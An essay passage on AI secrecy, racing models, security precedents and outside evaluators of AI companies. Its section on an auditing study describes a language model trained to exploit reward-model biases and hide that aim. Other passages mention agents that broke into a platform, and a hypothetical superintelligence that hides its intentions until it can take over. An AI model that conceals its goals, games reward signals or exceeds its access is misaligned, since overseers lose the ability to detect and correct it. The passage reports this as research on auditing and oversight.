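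Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he still thought a fast takeoff unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could afford, which would make a secret project conspicuous. Governments could then find it and stop it if the public demanded this strongly enough. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good, and pointed out that trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misrepresent what its emissions software did.

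The Volkswagen case is better evidence for outside testing than for open source, since researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, without seeing the code. Hibbard's point about computing power is stronger, but it doesn't remove Alexander's worry. If only a few institutions can build advanced AI, a published design is useless to a Dr. Amoral working in a garage, but a careless company with enough computing power can still use it.

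Alexander has since changed his view. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan because they did not yet know how much computing power and training would matter. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading developer. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but can't easily improve on it, which he finds less frightening. He is now neutral on whether companies should release their models' weights.

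### Bostrom's verdicts on openness

Unlike Alexander, who had treated openness as a single choice, Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately and distinguished its current effects from its effects when superintelligence is close.

In the near term, he thinks almost any openness is good. Ideas and software cost next to nothing to copy, so releasing them lets more people benefit. The medium term is harder to judge, because companies that cannot keep their discoveries secret may spend less on research. He thinks a single developer that chose to be open would probably still speed up progress, especially in theoretical work.

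For the long term, he asks how openness affects the control problem, which is his name for alignment, and the political problem of getting the people who hold such an AI to use it for the common good.

Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so more openness would mainly speed up everyone else. But Bostrom gives this argument little weight because he expects a small increase in openness to change the arrival date of advanced AI only slightly.

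He is much more worried about a close race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front. The leader then has less time to spend on safety. Suppose designing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI is working. A leader who is a year ahead can do this and still finish first, but one who is a month ahead must skip it or let somebody else win. A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance, such as ones that make an AI run a hundred times slower. And with more developers near the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without safeguards.

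A close race makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself, which is why Musk and Altman wanted one. But it also lowers the chance of what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making body that can solve the world's main coordination problems. He fears that without a singleton, somebody will eventually release a weapon that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against, such as an engineered microbe. He therefore thinks the political effects of a close race probably increase the risk of human extinction on balance. He also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same open code may copy the same flaw, and rivalry among AIs would not by itself make any of them care about people.

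His verdicts on particular disclosures follow from these effects:

| What a developer discloses | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, scientific ideas and code | Good now, probably bad close to superintelligence | The leader loses the time it could spend on safety |
| Data | Much like code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can contribute |
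| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Governments and the public can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals who expect to benefit have less reason to rush |

Whether openness about algorithms and code is good depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend life, somebody who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want it soon, and so to favour openness. That person may also welcome a close race, because it makes it more likely that everyone gets a share of the benefits. A future civilisation could be so wealthy that getting a small share rather than nothing would matter far more to an individual than getting a large share rather than a small one. Somebody who gives future generations equal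 weight will care more about whether humanity survives, and so will worry much more about losing the chance to pause than about a few years' delay. Openness about safety techniques and goals looks good on either view.

Bostrom considers publishing now and closing later, since today's ideas will probably have spread anyway by the time they become dangerous. But rivals cannot rely on a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it at the critical moment. Going from closed to open may also be easier than the reverse, which is a reason to start closed.

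*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) proposes a finer division of the technical material. Krakovna considered papers and data fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from them. She thought releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, because anyone with enough computing power could run it. She suggested publishing the code for the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it, so that the public could check the goal without being able to build the system.

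Current AI has made this attractive compromise harder to apply. A modern system's behaviour comes largely from training, so its stated objective can be a poor guide to what it will do. AI coding tools have also made it much easier to turn a paper into a working program.

### A model of the race

The claim that a narrow lead makes developers careless has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain ground by skimping on safety. The model uses five quantities:

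- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is large, cutting precautions seldom changes who wins.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the teams' enmity, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

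Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

If two teams compete with *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*) = 1.5/2 = 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. Neither team would benefit from cutting safety slightly further. If one cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, or 0.75, so the team would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be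 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. In this example, that is half the team's capability. If team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9, A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.45. A wins because its capability minus its safety level is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for B, and the risk of disaster is 40%. Across all possible capabilities, the winner's capability averages 1.0, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the average risk is 50%.

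If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, again up to 1. A is ahead by 0.3, so it chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. B could catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster if it won, so it has no reason to try. A leader with a big enough lead would take every precaution and run no risk, as A would if it had 1.4 and B had 0.2. Big leads are uncommon, though, and the average risk is 52%.

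The same formulas give the average risk of disaster in other cases with *µ* = 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Teams also take fewer risks when they are less hostile to each other. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals.

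These results concern what teams know about one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues did not model publishing a design, but their formula suggests its effect. A published design would help B catch up with A. If this shrank A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 and both teams knew it, A would cut its safety to 0.1, and the risk would rise from 70% to 90%. This example puts numbers on Bostrom's argument about close races. If publication also brought in new teams, the danger would usually grow further.

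The percentages depend on three strong assumptions. One is that the first AI determines the whole outcome, so only the winner's precautions matter. In a slow takeoff, coming second would be less of a loss, and several teams' precautions would matter. The second assumption is that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, although some safety work also makes an AI more useful. The third is that each team chooses its precautions once, so it can't respond to what its rival does. This last assumption matters most for the surprising result that ignorance is safer.

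### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers compete for years and adjust as they go. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to permanently stop development. Further development brings more profit but also risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. When the risk is high enough, each company would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

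If each company can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite limit. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have every reason to stop too. If the news travels too slowly, neither can count on a prompt response, and in some equilibria both keep going until disaster strikes, as it eventually must. Better information makes this race safer because the companies can use it to cooperate.

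Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), applies this to secrecy inside AI companies. In its model, two companies each choose how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, below 1. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. The safe course is for both to develop at speed *g*, and each might agree to that if it could trust the other.

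Suppose each company can hide its progress for a time *L*, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. If one company cheats by developing at full speed while its rival keeps to the pace of safety research, it will be ahead by *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival finds out. With *g* at one half and *L* at one year, the cheat gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Cheating becomes more tempting as *L* grows.

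How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk, suitably averaged, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race even if they see each other's progress immediately. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can keep to the safe speed however long the delay. Between those limits, cooperation generally lasts only if the companies learn of each other's progress soon enough. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

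Transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster news about the rival can make things worse, because each company waits to see the other stop first. Even faster news makes stopping safe again. Both papers also cover only two companies, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows how the risk grows, which no real developer does.

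Even so, these models are better than the 2013 one at describing what happens when developers can respond to each other. They strengthen the case for disclosing capabilities, on which Bostrom's verdict was mixed, but not for publishing designs. A company needs to know how far its rival has got, and an outside evaluator could tell it that without revealing how the rival did it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this role for evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

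*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In the 2013 model, the leader's precautions decide the outcome, and a large lead makes everyone safer. The experiment suggests that a large lead can also be dangerous, because rivals who can see it may become reckless. A group that hides its design to stay ahead might provoke this, although a game among volunteers is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

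### Attackers and defenders

A published design can also help people who are not trying to win any race, such as criminals and terrorists. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps such attackers more than it helps defenders. It argues that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about this from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually does more good than harm.

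Publication works well in that field because several conditions hold. Attackers may already know about the flaw or be about to find it, so they learn little from publication. Defenders have the skill and money to use the information. They can usually find a fix, and the software's maker can send it to millions of computers at little cost. If any of these conditions fails, publication may favour the attacker.

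Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the arguments for publishing software flaws would often fail for AI research. A method for producing convincing fake videos exploits people's trust in what they see, which a software patch can't fix. Defences may require new laws, habits or changes to physical systems, all of which take years. An attacker might also have been unable to develop the method without the published research. Whether publication reduces harm will vary from one piece of research to another, so a rule that suits software flaws can't settle the question for AI.

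Their test gives different results for different secrets held by Lantern, the imaginary charity whose algorithm makes training ten times cheaper. Publishing the algorithm would help careful and careless developers alike, and defenders would have no fix to install. Publishing a warning about a faulty training method would mostly help defenders, since developers could stop using that method.

The industry is divided on the same question about open weights. In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting them. The letter, which Simon Willison quotes, argues that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The letter's argument is stronger for finding problems than for fixing them.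 A developer can release a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone can retrain those to remove the safeguards.

Alexander accepts this risk for crime but not for a takeover by AI. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and governments to react strongly after the first serious incident, well before the damage becomes irreparable. But a superintelligence that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no warning. He takes some comfort from the closed models' lead, which he puts at about six months, because it would give their makers time to raise the alarm.

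### One small group among many developers

Dr. Good's secrecy matters in Alexander's story because Dr. Good is ahead. A small charity today would be competing with companies that have thousands of staff and far more computing power. The benefit of its secrecy would depend on how soon one of them would find the same design anyway.

Bostrom offers a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, building an AI requires a certain number of key ideas, and each researcher has a small, constant chance of finding each one. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand per year and the AI requires three ideas. In ten years, a charity with 20 researchers has about an 18% chance of finding any particular idea and a 0.6% chance of finding all three. If other developers publish two of them, the charity's chance of having all three rises to about 18%. Small groups therefore do badly when everyone keeps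 secrets, and a secretive charity does best if its rivals are open.

By the same numbers, the charity might gain little from its own secrecy. A company with 2,000 researchers would take six months on average to rediscover an idea the charity had hidden. If five such companies were looking independently, one of them would find it in about five weeks on average. The delay would be much longer for an idea that large companies had no reason to look for, perhaps because it came from an unfashionable approach. Secrecy would also keep the idea from smaller developers who could never have found it themselves, at least until one of the companies published it or let it leak.

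A group can also hold back its own development, but in Fudenberg and Koh's second model this can reduce the risk of disaster only if the group is ahead, because the risk depends only on the most advanced developer. Even then, the result depends on how its rival responds. In one of their examples, a leader slows down until a rival that never stops racing has caught up, and then starts racing again. The leader earns slightly less than if it had raced all along, and the world is safe only temporarily. A charity might accept the lower income, but its restraint would not make the rival stop.

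Setting up the charity could itself make the race closer. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor, and made further competitors more likely by sharing its results. A secretive group would avoid the second effect, but it would avoid the first only if its rivals did not suspect that it was close to success. Hiding its progress that well also makes mutual restraint harder.

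Some people who worry about the race now want the opposite of secrecy, provided that governments restrain everyone simultaneously. The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, part of a set of proposals from 2026, assumes a deal in which the United States and China limit the pace of AI research and inspect each other's data centres. Developers would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but heavily guard their models' weights. According to the plan, companies race to find better algorithms to gain an advantage over competitors, so they would gain much less from making a discovery first if it immediately became public. For instance, a company would have little reason to develop an AI that reasons in a form people can't read, because its competitors would have the same technique straight away.

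According to the plan, hidden projects would learn from the published algorithms. Its very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication. This would fall to 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area but could go home, and to 14% only if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. The plan describes bad regulation as a greater danger than hidden projects, and predicts that regulation will be better if outsiders can examine the evidence.

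A single charity that published its algorithms today would get few of these benefits. Its rivals would keep their own secrets and add its discoveries to them, so they would have as much reason to race as before. Competition also pushes developers towards secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A charity that discovers a dangerous shortcut still has good reason to withhold it, especially if others are unlikely to find it soon. It has much less reason to hide its goals, safety methods or progress.

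## Can a closed group find its own mistakes?

Hibbard wanted AI designs to be public, partly because he thought more readers would find more errors. Decades of experience in cryptography and programming only partly support that idea.

### Secret ciphers and open software

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret, such as a number, that the sender and receiver share. He reasoned that many people have to use an army's cipher, so the enemy will eventually capture a machine or a manual. The army can change a key in minutes, but replacing the whole system may take years.

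Modern cryptographers usually publish their designs so that outside experts can try to break them, though Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require it. When the US standards agency NIST wanted a new encryption standard in 1997, it asked for public proposals and invited everyone to attack them. Other cryptographers found a way to break one entry, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. The winner now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

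The makers of TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces use, kept its ciphers secret starting in the 1990s. In 2023, researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, who had extracted the ciphers from a radio, revealed that one cipher reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, short enough for an ordinary computer to try every key. The designers had weakened the cipher to satisfy export rules, and secrecy kept this from people who relied on it.

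But a closed group can also be ahead of everyone else. In the 1970s, IBM's cryptographers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and strengthened their own design against it. They kept the method secret at the request of the US National Security Agency, and academics published it only around 1990. IBM had some of the world's best cryptographers, though, and it published the cipher, so outsiders could still test it.

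The evidence on ordinary software is more mixed. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Yet a serious flaw called Heartbleed remained for two years in the public code of OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. Few people had read the code carefully, and OpenSSL had only one full-time developer.

Comparisons of many programs show little difference between open-source and proprietary code. In 2013 the testing firm Coverity reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source code and 0.72 in proprietary code. A year earlier the two figures had been almost equal. In 2011 Guido Schryen compared the published security flaws of 17 widely used programs. He found no significant difference between open and closed programs, and the developer's policy on fixing flaws mattered more.

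Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, suggested in 2002 why open and closed software might be about equally secure. In his model, a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the time testers have spent on it. Suppose hiding the code makes every search for flaws ten times slower. The maker's testers then leave ten times as much for attackers to find, but attackers also search ten times more slowly, so the two effects cancel.

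Secrecy makes flaws harder for both reviewers and attackers to find, and these effects cancel out only if harm requires an attacker. An AI with the wrong aim could do damage without anyone attacking it, so hiding its design would leave more flaws in place without protecting against that damage. But publishing the design would let a careless rival build it. A closed group therefore needs readers who will look hard for mistakes and won't copy the work. Experience with software suggests that a few such readers may be more useful than a large public that never reads the code.

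### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had expected about 5 megatons.

The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). The lithium was meant to produce tritium, a still heavier form that fuses easily with deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and the explosion produced enormous numbers of fast neutrons. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the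 uranium around the fuel.

Fallout reached inhabited islands, which the Americans did not evacuate until days later. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, whose radio operator died that September.

Los Alamos had many excellent physicists and a rival weapons laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952 partly to compete with it, but this did not prevent the error. Livermore also made a mistake in the same test series, when a bomb that should have yielded about a megaton produced 110 kilotons.

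It is hard to know whether openness would have helped. A laboratory with a source of fast neutrons could have measured their effect on lithium-7, but physicists outside the weapons programme had little reason to do so because the bomb's fuel was secret. The secrecy also protected less than it seemed to, because the Soviet Union had used lithium deuteride in a test in August 1953. Still, Bravo is famous because it went wrong, so we can't tell from it how often secret projects make such errors.

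### A model with a hidden aim

Los Alamos missed a fact about nature that others could have measured. A fault in a modern AI may instead lie in its weights, where someone who reads only the design would not see it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how well outsiders could find such a fault.

They began by giving a language model a hidden aim. Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to features that users don't want. The researchers made up 52 such biases, for example that reward models like recipes with chocolate in them, even where chocolate doesn't belong. They then trained the model in three steps:

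- They trained it on invented documents that described the biases and stated that AI models exploit them.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.
- They trained it to conceal this aim when users asked about it.

The finished model also exploited the other five biases, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of scoring well with reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

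Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams looked for odd behaviour and then searched for its cause. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They could trace a feature linked to a strange answer to related passages in the training data, where they found the documents about reward models that explained the behaviour.

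An outsider who can only chat with a system may therefore miss something that a person with the weights and data could find in days. If a charity published its design plan and offered a public chatbot, its critics would be in much the same position as the fourth team, and might not discover that training had produced an aim that wasn't in the plan.

The experiment can't show which kind of access mattered most, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. The case was also easier than a real one, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents that nearly stated the answer. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such documents. In a follow-up, however, researchers who already knew the answer got the model to reveal its aim through chat by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in concealment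 worked less well.

### How AI companies admit outsiders

Until recently, outside testers worked under tight restrictions. OpenAI's standard terms, described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required them to sign confidentiality agreements and get written approval before publishing. In 2026 the leading companies began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who are meant to have nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee.

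Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. It therefore shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak through evaluators who also work with other companies. Anthropic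 may still share details when a risk assessment really needs them. The six also work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. All four can publish findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, the company had said it wanted time to fix problems before assessors disclosed them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

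The detailed terms vary:

| Assessor and host | Who decides whether to publish | What the host can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Text in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | Anything, by withholding approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential evidence, and statements by staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
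| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can object publicly without revealing the missing text. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

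AI companies pay some assessors but not others. METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce also refuses payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all assessors payment or credits, regardless of their results. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

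### What confidential reviewers have found

Reviewers with confidential access have caught mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also considered the sample too small and noted that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

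METR later had a more important disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same work shows how redaction can keep important evidence from readers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that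 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the missing details made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. In 2011, the Singularity Institute gave much the same safety reason for withholding research.

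Redaction does less damage on some subjects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR said that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evidence about what speeds up research is itself useful to competitors, unlike a description of a model's bad behaviour.

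Outside investigators need enough time and staff as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

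### When the host chooses the reviewer

All these arrangements depend on the host's cooperation. A company can invite lenient reviewers, keep them away from awkward subjects, or decline to invite them back. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

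OpenAI's terms have attracted sharper criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Apollo's researchers can have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved, unless they involve the company first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

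OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A better defence is that the restrictions will be public, because Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic also show that an invited reviewer can contradict the company it reviews.

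That defence works against a host that hides evidence from a good reviewer, but it does much less against one that picks a bad reviewer or ends the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners. An AI developer couldn't dismiss its reviewers either if an outside body assigned them and paid them from a common fund, but that would need a law or a binding agreement among developers.

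Honest reviewers may still disagree about what the evidence means. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Assessors often have to make judgements that other experts would want to examine, whereas a financial auditor can check accounts against accepted rules. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed regular public reporting.

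### What a small charity could copy

Lantern, the imaginary charity with twenty researchers, could do some of this. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time. Lantern has no product to protect, so it could let reviewers publish anything except its dangerous algorithm. But it might still struggle to find reviewers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the organisation has had trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The best evaluators will usually have more urgent work at larger developers.

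Reviewers are also a bigger risk to a small group's secret. Six outsiders would make up almost a quarter of the people who knew Lantern's secrets, while barely changing the number who know Anthropic's. Anthropic can withhold its architecture from METR and still learn a lot from tests of its models. But if Lantern's whole case for safety depends on a new architecture, reviewers who can't see it couldn't check the part that most needs it. Lantern might be tempted to use only trusted friends, who would be less likely to leak but more likely to share its mistaken assumptions.

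A closed group could split its researchers into two teams and have each look for mistakes in the other's work. This keeps the work secret, but both teams may miss the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

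Suppose each of Lantern's teams misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% of serious errors would get past both. But if half of what each team misses comes from a shared assumption, just over 5% would. Outsiders with a different background would help more. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and according to VentureBeat, Anthropic said no single team could explore every useful test. Lantern could arrange a similar exchange with another developer if its models were safe to share.

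Constant scrutiny might get in the way of early research, and MIRI has claimed that its researchers think better in private. That is a reason to schedule reviews for important decisions, such as starting a large training run, and not for half-formed ideas.

Lantern could also publish a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The list of assumptions might be the most valuable part for outsiders. A similar document for Castle Bravo would have had to state that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. A nuclear physicist could have questioned that assumption without seeing the rest of the bomb's design, but publishing it would also have revealed one of the fuel's ingredients. Lantern would have to decide whether to show each assumption to the public or only to reviewers sworn to secrecy.

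## Can the secret be kept?

A group can lose a secret to a spy, a thief, a former employee or a careful reader of its publications. It can also keep the secret and still lose its advantage if someone else makes the same discovery. Hibbard thought in 2003 that important algorithms could not stay secret for long. Most of the well-documented evidence comes from nuclear physics and cryptography, where governments have since opened many of their files.

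### Szilard's publication ban

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear bombs since 1933. He realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those might set off another nucleus, causing a chain reaction. In January 1939, as a refugee in New York, he learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released, and Szilard wanted to keep that number from Germany.

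In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs Szilard's plan from the physicists' letters and telegrams. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Many leading physicists agreed. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but accepted the majority's wish to delay his paper. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but went along with the attempt, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future results.

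Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused. His team had already reported that splitting uranium releases some neutrons. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. He also risked losing the funding he needed for nuclear power research if others published first. An American news report had wrongly implied that scientists in Washington had already announced his result, which made the request look pointless.

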